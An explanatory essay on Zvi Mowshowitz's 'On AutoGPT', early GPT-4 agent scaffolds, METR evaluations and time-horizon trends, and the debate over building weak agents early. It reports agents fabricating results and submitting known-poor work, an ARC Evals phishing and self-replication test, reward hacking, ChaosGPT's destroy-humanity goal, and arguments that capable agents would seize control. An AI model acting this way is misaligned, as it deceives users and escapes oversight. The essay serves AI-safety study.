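# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On AutoGPT" and the first agents built on GPT-4

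## How AutoGPT and similar programs made GPT-4 act on its own

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* is a long post about programs that ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, in a loop so that it pursued a goal without a person typing each request. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published it in April 2023, within weeks of the release of AutoGPT, the best known of these programs. He thought the programs had achieved almost nothing so far but would get much better. He also thought it was good that people were building them so early, because weak agents would give some warning of what strong ones might do. The post ends with 24 predictions.

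### What GPT-4 lacked

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), which means OpenAI trained it to continue text. It responds to a prompt with a continuation, then does nothing until the next prompt arrives. It could write a sensible plan for a market study, but it could not, by itself, open a web page, save a file or resume the study the next morning, and it kept no memory from one call to the next.

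An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next. To make one out of an LLM, a programmer writes a scaffold (also called a wrapper or harness), an ordinary program that prompts the model, runs the actions it chooses and sends back the results. The programmer Simon Willison defines LLM agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". By that definition, AutoGPT was already an agent in April 2023, though not a good one.

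Mowshowitz stressed that GPT-4 in its basic form had no goals, and that this severely limited what it could get done. The scaffold supplied a goal very crudely, by writing it into every prompt.

### One AutoGPT cycle

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, as open-source code. Weng (2023), in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, reproduces its system prompt, the standing text that the scaffold sent to the model ahead of everything else. Most of the design is visible there. A run went like this:

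1. The user typed a name for the agent, a short role and up to five goals. This happened once, at the start.
2. The scaffold copied these into the system prompt. The prompt also held some rules (decide without the user's help, pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications") and a numbered menu of 20 commands. With these the model could search Google, put a question to a web page, read and write files, run Python code, send a tweet, start helper agents on the cheaper GPT-3.5, do nothing, or declare the job complete.
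3. The model replied in JSON, a rigid text format that ordinary programs can read. One part of the reply, "thoughts", had fields for the current idea, the reasoning, a short bulleted plan, some self-criticism and a line for the user. The other part named one command and its arguments.
4. The scaffold parsed the reply and pulled out the command. The user could let it go ahead or type a comment instead.
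5. The scaffold ran the command and turned whatever came back into text, such as a list of search results or a notice that a file now existed.
6. It added that text to the record of the run, built a new prompt from the system prompt and as much of the record as would fit, and called the model again.

Much of the trouble came from the limit on how much text would fit in the prompt. Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (word fragments, with 1,000 tokens making about 750 words). According to figures Willison gave in 2023, the standard GPT-4 could take about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. GPT-3.5, which people without access to GPT-4 had to use for everything, could take about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. AutoGPT's prompt gave the limit as "~4000 word", which was too high for GPT-3.5, and included an instruction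 to save important information to files immediately. But a saved file only helped if the model later issued the command to read it, which required the file's name to be in the current prompt.

As an invented example, suppose the only goal is a one-page market research report on bicycle lights. In the first cycle, the model replies with the Google command and the search term "best-selling bicycle lights", and the scaffold returns ten links. In the second cycle, the model picks a link and attaches the question "Which models sell best and what do they cost?" The scaffold fetches the page and returns a short answer with three names and prices. In the third cycle, the model writes those names and prices to a file called notes.txt, and the scaffold returns a confirmation.

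The model has no memory of the first three calls when the fourth begins. It has only the goal, the list of commands and whatever part of the record the scaffold has sent. The obvious next step is to find a second source or write a first draft if the record is complete, but to search for best-selling bicycle lights if the answer from the second cycle is missing.

### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, came out at around the same time. It kept a list of tasks, whereas AutoGPT prompted the model for one command at a time. The software company LangChain rebuilt BabyAGI as a worked example, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* shows the loop in code. The scaffold takes the first task off the list, prompts the model to carry it out, and stores the answer in a database. It then prompts the model for new tasks, including that answer in the prompt. With a third prompt,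 it has the model put the list in order, and the loop starts again.

The first version of BabyAGI had no commands, so nothing acted on the model's answers, and "carry out" overstates what it did with its tasks. LangChain's guide describes a program that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's sample run, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco, but the model has no access to weather data. The output for one task states that the forecast has been gathered, with a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. The output for the next gives a range of 60 to 70. Both forecasts are made up, and the code helps explain why they disagree. Before each task, the scaffold looks up to five earlier tasks but gives the model only their names, not their results.

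The list of waiting tasks also grew, from five after the first cycle to nine after the second, because each answer could prompt several new tasks and the instructions for reordering forbade removing any. The run ended after three cycles only because the guide's code set that as the maximum.

Mowshowitz at first mixed up the two programs' authors and credited AutoGPT to a venture capitalist who could not code. A reader pointed out the mistake in the comments under *On AutoGPT*, adding that the post's diagram also came from BabyAGI, and Mowshowitz corrected the text. The corrected post still calls Nakajima's BabyAGI "BabyGPT". It also describes AutoGPT as a queue of tasks that the system keeps extending and re-prioritising, which fits BabyAGI better than it fits the command-by-command loop in AutoGPT's own prompt.

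### The town of 25 characters

Park, Morris and colleagues at Stanford and Google addressed the memory problem more carefully in *Generative Agents* (2023), a paper Mowshowitz discussed in the same post. They built a small video-game town called Smallville and filled it with 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5. Each character started with one paragraph of description. After that, everything it did or observed went into its memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences.

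The memory stream soon outgrew the context window, so the scaffold had to choose which memories to send. It scored each one on three things:

- **Recency.** The score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance.** The model rated each memory from 1 to 10 when it was new. Cleaning up a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
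- **Relevance.** The scaffold turned the memory and the current situation into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and measured how closely they pointed the same way.

It then rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and added them up with equal weight:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The prompt included the highest-scoring memories that fit. Without rescaling, recency would hardly affect the ranking, because the raw score falls only to about 0.79 over two game days. Rescaling sets the recency score of the stalest memory to 0 and that of the freshest to 1.

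Retrieval alone left the characters rather shallow. When Park and colleagues asked the student Klaus whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he named a dormitory neighbour he only passed in the corridor, because that name came up most often in his memories. So they added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold sent the model the latest 100 memories and prompted it for high-level questions that those memories could answer. The scaffold then retrieved memories relevant to each question, prompted the model for general conclusions that cited the supporting memories, and stored the conclusions as new memories. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

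The last part was planning. When the model was asked moment by moment what Klaus should do, it had him eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Each answer was plausible on its own. The researchers therefore had the model draft the whole day in five to eight chunks, then split those into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan was kept in memory with everything else.

The simulation worked well enough to be charming. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two game days, 12 others had heard about it, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but never put it in their plans. In a separate test, 100 people ranked interview answers by believability. The full system ranked first, and its answers became less believable with each component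 the researchers removed.

But believability is a much easier standard to meet than the one AutoGPT faced. Isabella told an interviewer that a candidate for mayor would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her so. Such an invention does little harm in a game, but in a market research report it would be a false statement about a competitor. Mowshowitz also noticed that, as far as he could tell, the town had no economy and nothing in it pushed the characters towards long-term goals or subtasks. Simulating two days of game time cost thousands of dollars and took several days of computing.

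### Where the loop broke

AutoGPT's users often saw it repeat steps it had already done, much as Klaus ate three lunches. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, describes a test from April 23, his third attempt to get something out of the program. He first asked for help with an investment portfolio. AutoGPT searched for the state of the market and then for the best-performing stocks, and downloaded a Forbes article. It then tried to download the same article again, and kept trying after he typed in a request for some mutual funds.

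Corin restarted with the same goals. This time the model produced a reasonable five-point plan and chose the command "do_nothing". Corin typed that he wanted some stock tickers worth investing in, but the model repeated the same five points, the same self-criticism and "do_nothing". This was probably because the record now consisted largely of that plan, and a model trained to continue text will often continue a pattern already in that text. The self-criticism field didn't help, since the model filled it with general remarks about sound financial principles and never mentioned that nothing was happening.

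Much of the repetition comes from forgetting. If the record of a finished subtask falls outside the context window, or never enters it in a usable form, the subtask looks unfinished to the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window when AutoGPT went "off the rails". Distraction has a similar cause, because the latest search result takes up far more of the prompt than a one-line goal does. A reader commenting on *On AutoGPT* described both continual tangents and "do_nothing" loops.

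In his cooking tests, Corin asked AutoGPT for a dinner-party menu, and it found a suitable article. But the browsing command returned only an answer to a question the model had written beforehand, in this case which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance. The scaffold reported that the article did not answer that exact question, and the model never received the recipes in a form it could use.

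The loop also sometimes broke because the scaffold could act only on a reply it could parse. A missing bracket or a conversational sentence before the JSON left it with no command to run. Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code dealt with formatting. Later in 2023, OpenAI made this easier by letting developers describe their functions to the model and get back a structured request to call one, as Willison reported.

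The worst failures looked like successes. The program recorded whatever the model wrote and, on the next cycle, used it the same way as a real search result. A person in a chat can object to an invented temperature before asking the next question, but in a loop that temperature becomes the data for the weather report. When Corin reduced his request to finding one simple, healthy recipe and saving it to a file, AutoGPT visited the same website several times, then recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup with a broken link. He could not tell whether the site had moved the page or the model had made up the address.

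All of this cost money, including the cycles that did nothing. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Take a run of 50 steps that nearly fills the window each time, with 7,000 tokens in and 500 out:

- input: 7 × $0.03 = $0.21 per step
- output: 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.03 per step
- total: 50 × $0.24 = $12

Of that $12, $10.50 pays for text sent to the model, most of which it has already received in earlier steps. Shorter prompts would have cost less but left out more of those steps. The total is low for a finished market study but high if the agent only makes 50 attempts to download one article.

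### The verdict in April 2023

The agents still generated excitement. On April 15, *Fortune* published an article by Kahn (2023) with the headline "BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm". AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub on April 21, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, published on Sequoia's own site, Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked" and judged that agents were better at planning than at acting.

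Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then admitted that this was not quite fair. Some people reported that it was good at market research, and faster than using GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot directly. There was also a claim about "complex conversations with customers", but no evidence that anyone was really doing it. He allowed that AutoGPT might save the user some prodding. Otherwise, the successes he had heard of were things that GPT-4 or Bing could do without it.

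Mowshowitz's evidence was mostly that people supposedly amazed by AutoGPT were not posting results. He granted that most users have better things to do than brag online, but still found the lack of bragging striking. This is weak evidence about a program a few weeks old, and one reader replied with the example of a man who said AutoGPT had set up a web server for him. Most people who tested it reached a conclusion similar to Mowshowitz's. Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address and did not get the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* saw a lot of potential in such tools but thought AutoGPT might be "too autonomous to be useful", because it never asked what the user meant and gave little chance to correct it. Corin typed in corrections, but they changed nothing. He called it a cool toy and went back to using language models as a tool in his own work.

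## Whether better scaffolds or better models made agents work

Mowshowitz concluded little from AutoGPT's failures about what agents might eventually do, because almost nobody had tried to fix those failures yet. Memory, focus, self-reflection, plug-ins, prompts and subtask monitoring could all get better, he wrote, "even with zero fundamental innovations or other AI advances". He thought the loops would be easy to fix. He didn't know how well the obvious remedies for distraction would work, but expected them to help at least somewhat. Either way, he thought, tinkering would soon show which problems were hard for the LLM itself and which only needed the right scaffold.

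He based his case for large jumps in ability on subtasks. He compared AutoGPT to a recursive program, in which a function splits a problem into smaller ones and calls itself on each, until each is small enough to solve directly. In the invented report on bicycle lights, "write the report" would call "compare the prices", which would call "find the price of this model", a single web search. Once an agent could reliably compare prices, it could treat that whole job as one step in a larger task.

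Mowshowitz expected agents to improve through both better scaffolds and better models. He expected the next generation of models to make agents much more robust, and guessed that important economic effects would start at around the level of a GPT-4.5. But he didn't estimate how much of the improvement would come from each source. The split matters in practice because anyone can write a scaffold in a weekend, while only a few companies can train a leading model.

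### How small errors ruin long tasks

A function in an ordinary program returns the right answer every time, if the programmer wrote it correctly. An LLM working on a subtask doesn't. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error anywhere ruins the result. Then:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. If a longer task calls that 20-step task five times in a row, the chance that all five calls succeed is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. So recursion gives a long task some structure but doesn't make it more reliable unless something checks each result before the next call uses it.

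Recovery helps a lot. If the agent notices half of its errors and retries each of those once, a step that used to succeed 95% of the time now succeeds with probability

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.974

and 20 such steps succeed 59% of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 97.4% (95% plus recovery) | 59% | 7% | 26 |
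| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. The difference between success rates of 99% and 99.9% would be hard to notice on any single step.

The formula ignores that some errors are harmless, that some steps are much harder than others, and that an agent can mistake a correct step for an error and undo it. Its worst assumption is probably independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, only one task in 32 would come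 out the same way all six times. Many failures must therefore come from something particular to the task that the model can't do, and a scaffold that simply retries will fail again on those tasks.

### What the 2023 tests found

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center that tested early models for dangerous autonomy. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's pilot test of how close agents were to getting by without people, which would mean earning money, buying computing power and installing copies of themselves. The team built four agents and gave each one 12 tasks that it considered easier than getting by alone, for 48 runs in total. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a consenting student's login details with a fake email.

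Two of the agents used the release version of GPT-4, one in a simple scaffold and the other in a delegating scaffold. The simple scaffold prompted the model to reason in writing, ran its commands and dropped the oldest actions when the context window was full. The delegating scaffold could also hand subtasks to new subagents, each with a fresh context window, and pass messages between them. This delegation is close to the recursion Mowshowitz had in mind. The other two agents used the delegating scaffold, one with an early version of GPT-4 and the other with Anthropic's Claude. All four agents completed only the easiest tasks.

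With the delegating scaffold, GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions in its attempt at the fake email. It began by delegating research on the student without mentioning that the student was at Harvard, so the research covered someone else with the same name, and the agent personalised the email for that person. It built a copy of Harvard's login page from its own written summary of the page, so the copy was completely unconvincing. When it tried to sign up for web hosting, it used a made-up email address instead of the one on its server. A security check stopped it at one provider, and it got stuck clicking the wrong element on another's site.

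The first of these mistakes occurs only when an agent delegates. Giving a subagent a fresh context window avoids an overfull prompt, but the subagent then has only the information its parent included in the request.

The release version of GPT-4 completed three more of the 12 tasks than the early version did with the same scaffold. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) between the two versions to be more helpful and harmless, without aiming at anything like these tasks. Three tasks is a small difference when each agent tries each task once, but it suggests that training could improve an agent even as a side effect. Kinniment and colleagues also thought that scaffolds and prompts made a significant difference, and that these might improve rapidly because so few researchers had worked on them. Some of their own fixes were a single sentence, such as an instruction to print variables,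 which they added because GPT-4 kept failing to display the ones it was trying to inspect.

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, kept AutoGPT's loop and changed the model inside it, using two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that exactly matches a description, from more than a million listings copied from Amazon. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. In some runs, the researchers also changed the scaffold so that the prompt included actions suggested by a small specialist model trained on examples of the same kind of task.

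| Model in the AutoGPT loop | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with suggestions | 32% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with suggestions | 23% | 3.0% |

On ALFWorld, the choice of model mattered far more than the suggestions did. GPT-4 completed 65 games and GPT-3.5 completed 10, while suggestions helped GPT-4 complete only four more and made GPT-3.5 worse. On WebShop, however, suggestions brought GPT-3.5 almost level with unaided GPT-4. The specialist model that supplied them scored 22.7% by itself, so GPT-3.5 may have done little more than follow its suggestions. The improvement came from this other trained model, and the scaffold only connected it to GPT-3.5. Simpler scaffolding also mattered, since Yang and colleagues got poor results until they added one to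 three worked examples of how to use the tools.

### Training on whole tasks

Training on human text made GPT-4 good at first steps, because people write down many plans and correct commands. It gave the model much less practice at continuing after a mistake, because people rarely publish logs of someone downloading the same article five times and then working out what is wrong. After an error, the prompt looks less like the text the model learned from, so the next step is less reliable, and another error makes the prompt even less familiar. In the formula, p therefore falls as the run goes on.

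Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks lets a model practise on its own mistakes. The developer puts the model in a scaffold and gives it a task with a result that a program can check, such as a bug whose fix must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, each of which may involve dozens of actions. The training program scores the attempts, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. In one common method, the strength and direction of the adjustment depend on

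reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

If 3 of 16 attempts pass the tests, and a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, the average is about 0.19. Subtracting that average from each score gives +0.81 for a pass and −0.19 for a failure. Attempts in which the model reads the error message and reverses an earlier edit that may have caused it will pass more often than those in which it carries on regardless. Over thousands of tasks, the model therefore learns to check its work and recover, without anyone labeling the good actions. AutoGPT's scaffold also required self-criticism at every step, but this produced platitudes, whereas reinforcement learning rewards self-criticism only when it leads to a better result.

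Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the work, so METR's staff look for this in the model's test runs before they publish a score.

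### What was left for scaffolds to add

In February 2026, METR tested whether the best-known commercial scaffolds made trained agents any better. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both sold to programmers, with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a very simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the scaffold runs the highest-rated one.

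METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. It resampled its data many times to see how much the ranking depended on chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary score.

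This result counts against the view that tinkering made agents work. Claude Code and Codex have to-do lists and elaborate prompts, and a lot of engineering went into them. Claude Code can also create subagents to search and plan. These tools have much of what Mowshowitz wanted in 2023, yet Opus 4.5 did equally well in a bare loop with less machinery than AutoGPT had.

The comparison has its own limits, though. Companies design these products for a programmer who checks on the work, but METR ran them without one. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, although it doubted that using that version would have more than doubled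 the time horizon.

A tie between good scaffolds is also consistent with the larger effects of 2023. A model can't shop online without a working browser, so the first usable browser makes an enormous difference, while its third refinement adds very little. A scaffold also adds less if training has already taught the model to plan and check. The suggestions in WebShop gave the models knowledge specific to that shop, whereas METR's general-purpose scaffolds contained no such specialist help.

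The fit between model and scaffold also matters. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Testing every model in the same scaffold may therefore favour one of them, while testing each model in its best scaffold will show less difference between scaffolds.

### Constantin's objection

Sarah Constantin doubted that this kind of tinkering would produce real agents. In her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, she accepts that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would be an existential risk and that building one is physically possible. But she didn't expect one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s either.

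One was a causal model. An agent pursuing a goal has to predict what its actions will cause, and knowing which things usually occur together isn't enough for that. A reader of the essay gave the example of wind and swaying trees. Someone who can only watch them, and can't shake a tree to see whether a breeze starts, will have trouble working out which causes which.

The other was a goal that survives a change of ontology, the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A chess engine trained on positions in one format generally can't play from positions in another. Likewise, an agent with a goal tied to one description of the world might lose track of the goal when it learns a better description.

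Constantin also thought researchers had little incentive to fix all this. Machine learning researchers advanced their careers by steadily improving existing methods, so a deeper advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types". She hoped someone might persuade them not to push their ideas too hard.

Mowshowitz admired the essay but disagreed with most of it. He couldn't see how a working model of the world could leave out causality, so he expected causal reasoning to emerge as world models improved, without anyone adding it on purpose. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and called this "a key and perhaps fatal weakness", but he thought that scaffolds could make an agent's goals as robust as a human's after people across the internet had tinkered with them for years. He was confident that she was wrong about incentives, since a real agent would be so powerful that people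 would pursue the profit even at the risk of their lives.

Constantin fully conceded the argument about incentives to Mowshowitz. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew her 2023 essay as written and said that she had "seriously underrated the AI industry". She now argued that individual people may be lazy and conventional, but a giant pile of money selects for the groups that aren't. For instance, she had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She also came to expect that the industry would eventually build minds as fully intelligent as human ones, though she still doubted that the models of the time had agency.

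Later agents mostly support Mowshowitz on causality. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent probably could not do that from correlations alone, because it has to change something, run the program and work out what the change did. Reinforcement learning lets a model run a vast number of such experiments. Mowshowitz's phrase "without doing it on purpose" is therefore only half right, because companies deliberately trained models to act, even if they never set out to teach them a causal model.

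He was less right in expecting persistence to come from wrappers and a crowd of tinkerers. Claude Code tied with a bare loop, which suggests that most persistence now comes from training inside a few companies. Constantin's worry about changing ontologies is harder to judge, because a debugging task has a fixed goal in plain words, and an agent can finish it without reconsidering what those words refer to.

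### Time horizons

METR's time horizons provide the longest record of how far agents have come. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times those who succeed. Each agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

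GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. People had been tinkering with scaffolds for two years when METR published its first horizons in March 2025, so this low figure is evidence that better scaffolds could not have taken GPT-4 very far. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That is about 400 times GPT-4's figure, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. In the simple model of compounding errors, tasks 400 times as long require an uncorrected error rate 400 times lower.

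Horizons have also been growing faster. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update that METR published in January 2026, estimated that they had recently grown about tenfold a year and linked this to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In the November report, horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

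The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The January update, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

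A bigger question is whether the horizons carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and agents do worse on messier ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

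METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgment. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful.

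## Why Mowshowitz wanted weak agents built early

In April 2023, AutoGPT struggled to find a soup recipe. Mowshowitz thought this was a good time for people to experiment with agents, because a program that gets stuck on a recipe can't do much damage. He wanted to avoid what he called an agent overhang, in which models become very capable before anyone makes them into agents, so that dangerous agents could appear suddenly.

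Mowshowitz illustrated the danger with an imaginary GPT-N, far better than people at a wide range of tasks but able only to answer questions. A user could ask it how to build safe fusion plants and get its best answer, and the model would not try to get anything built. His Plan A was to keep AI in that form. He gave up on it because someone would put GPT-N in a loop like AutoGPT's, and the first capable agent anyone had to deal with might then be superhuman. Plan B was to make agents out of GPT-4 now. His case for it runs roughly like this:

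1. People will turn models into agents, whatever anyone asks of them.
2. Agents built on weak models can do only limited harm.
3. People will notice when these agents fail or misbehave.
4. Having noticed, they will correct the problem before the next models arrive.
5. Meeting gradually stronger agents is therefore safer than meeting very strong ones all at once.

He was less sure of this than a numbered list suggests. He wrote that gradual exposure would "hopefully" provide fire alarms, meaning visible events that persuade people a danger is real while there is still time to act. And even if all five statements are true, it doesn't follow that people should build agents early. That takes a sixth, which Mowshowitz never states:

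6. Building agents early doesn't bring dangerous ones forward by more than the warning is worth.

He also admitted that a dangerous agent might not need a scaffold. A model that predicts human text well has to be able to simulate people pursuing goals, and he didn't know whether training could turn that ability into goals of the model's own. If it could, watching AutoGPT would give little warning, because the dangerous agent would come directly from training.

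### Asking people not to

Mowshowitz supported the first step of his argument with a joke. He wrote that humans had already had their chance to kindly not build agents, and it "Didn't go great". A reader replied that the evidence for this was AutoGPT, and that if Richards had never released it, Mowshowitz could have concluded that restraint works. The reader also doubted that anyone had really asked people not to build agents, since AI safety researchers had objected only feebly and governance experts weren't calling for a ban.

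The reader was right that nobody had made a serious attempt. But BabyAGI also existed, and asking programmers not to write a short program fails as soon as one of them writes it anyway.

Restraint looks more feasible for strong agents, because only a few companies can afford the training they depend on. Governments could have regulated those companies, though the profits at stake made voluntary restraint unlikely. Because training matters so much, GPT-4 also had less untapped capability than Mowshowitz feared, and no clever wrapper was about to make it dangerous.

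### What an early start costs

*The Agency Overhang*, a post from the same month, starts from the same worry but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that an overhang makes experiments with agents more dangerous, because GPT-4 was already superhuman in several respects. Rushing to build agents, it says, "would just make us less safe". It proposes pausing large training runs and studying agents built on weaker models such as GPT-3, under tight security and without publishing results about their capabilities. Researchers would move to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only once they understood how the weaker agents' goals formed.

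Both posts therefore recommend studying weak agents before strong ones. But Mowshowitz was happy for the whole internet to take part, and his plan didn't depend on a pause that nobody had agreed to, as the other post's did.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, put rough numbers on the trade in *Thoughts on sharing information* (2023). He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day in 2023, about half a day would come back later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers can then study systems closer to the dangerous ones. On these terms, an early start pays off if

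(days given back later) × (value of a later day, in 2023 days) > 1

His central guesses are that each early day given up brings back 0.5 days later, and that a later day is worth two early ones. Those guesses exactly break even (0.5 × 2 = 1), which fits his description of himself as ambivalent about speed. If only 0.2 days come back, a later day has to be worth more than five early ones for the trade to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured either number, so the sixth statement remains a matter of judgement.

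Christiano tentatively favoured better agents because he thought an agent made of steps people could read was safer than a larger model that did the same work internally. He thought such agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend) appeared. A commenter correctly predicted that developers would instead train agents end to end with reinforcement learning.

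### ChaosGPT and goals in plain English

Soon after AutoGPT's release, someone gave a copy of it the goal of destroying humanity, named it ChaosGPT and posted a video of the run. It tried to recruit other GPT models and otherwise worked aimlessly, making no progress toward the goal. Mowshowitz saw the episode as a partial answer to the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity, which was that some human would tell it to.

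Mowshowitz expected well-meant goals to be dangerous too. His examples included ending world hunger and delivering coffee every morning at 8 sharp "no matter what". He thought a sufficiently able agent would find that taking control was the easiest way to achieve almost any such goal.

One reader thought this would require the model to misunderstand its instructions badly, and proposed testing whether a model thinks an AI has satisfied a man's request to end cancer if it kills all life on Earth. The reader asked GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as technically yes. Another reader asked GPT-4 four times. Each time it acknowledged that the cancer was gone but added that the man had surely meant something else, and when the reader had it reduce each answer to one word, all four were no. This is mildly reassuring about comprehension, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that understands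 what people want will act on it.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Seth Herd argued that agents like AutoGPT could make alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, much easier. They take goals and reason in English, so a user can add "don't harm anyone" and then read the agent's reasoning. Commenting on Mowshowitz's post, he called such agents easy to align, at least on the surface. He expected the public to pressure anyone who ran one without safeguards.

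A reader replied that Herd was relying on a model that OpenAI had put great effort into making well behaved. The reader added that others could train that behaviour out, and that the effort showed alignment wasn't easy. Herd agreed that the bots benefited from this training. He also listed the weaknesses of his own idea: the agent can misread its goal, lose track of it among its subtasks or drift away from it as it learns.

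Reactions to ChaosGPT also show that a weak agent is an unreliable fire alarm. Herd wrote that ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity. A commenter on his post watched the same sort of bumbling and became less worried about GPT-4 and its successors.

### Gold and money

Mowshowitz thought harmless agents wouldn't stay harmless, so he wanted experiments at every stage to find out how much damage they could do. He sketched one for a multiplayer online game. An agent is told to collect as much gold as possible, with no instruction to take over. It also needs to play well, perhaps through separate game-playing software, and to know of some way to gain power beyond having one strong character. In *Eve Online*, for example, players can pay for subscriptions with in-game currency. A profitable agent could buy a second account, then a third, and eventually shut its competitors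 out of everything worth farming.

He called the plan half-baked and said its main danger was that, for an agent that can talk to human players, the best way to win "might not stop at the game's edge". A game about conquest would be simpler to run but less convincing, because an agent that takes over would only be playing as intended.

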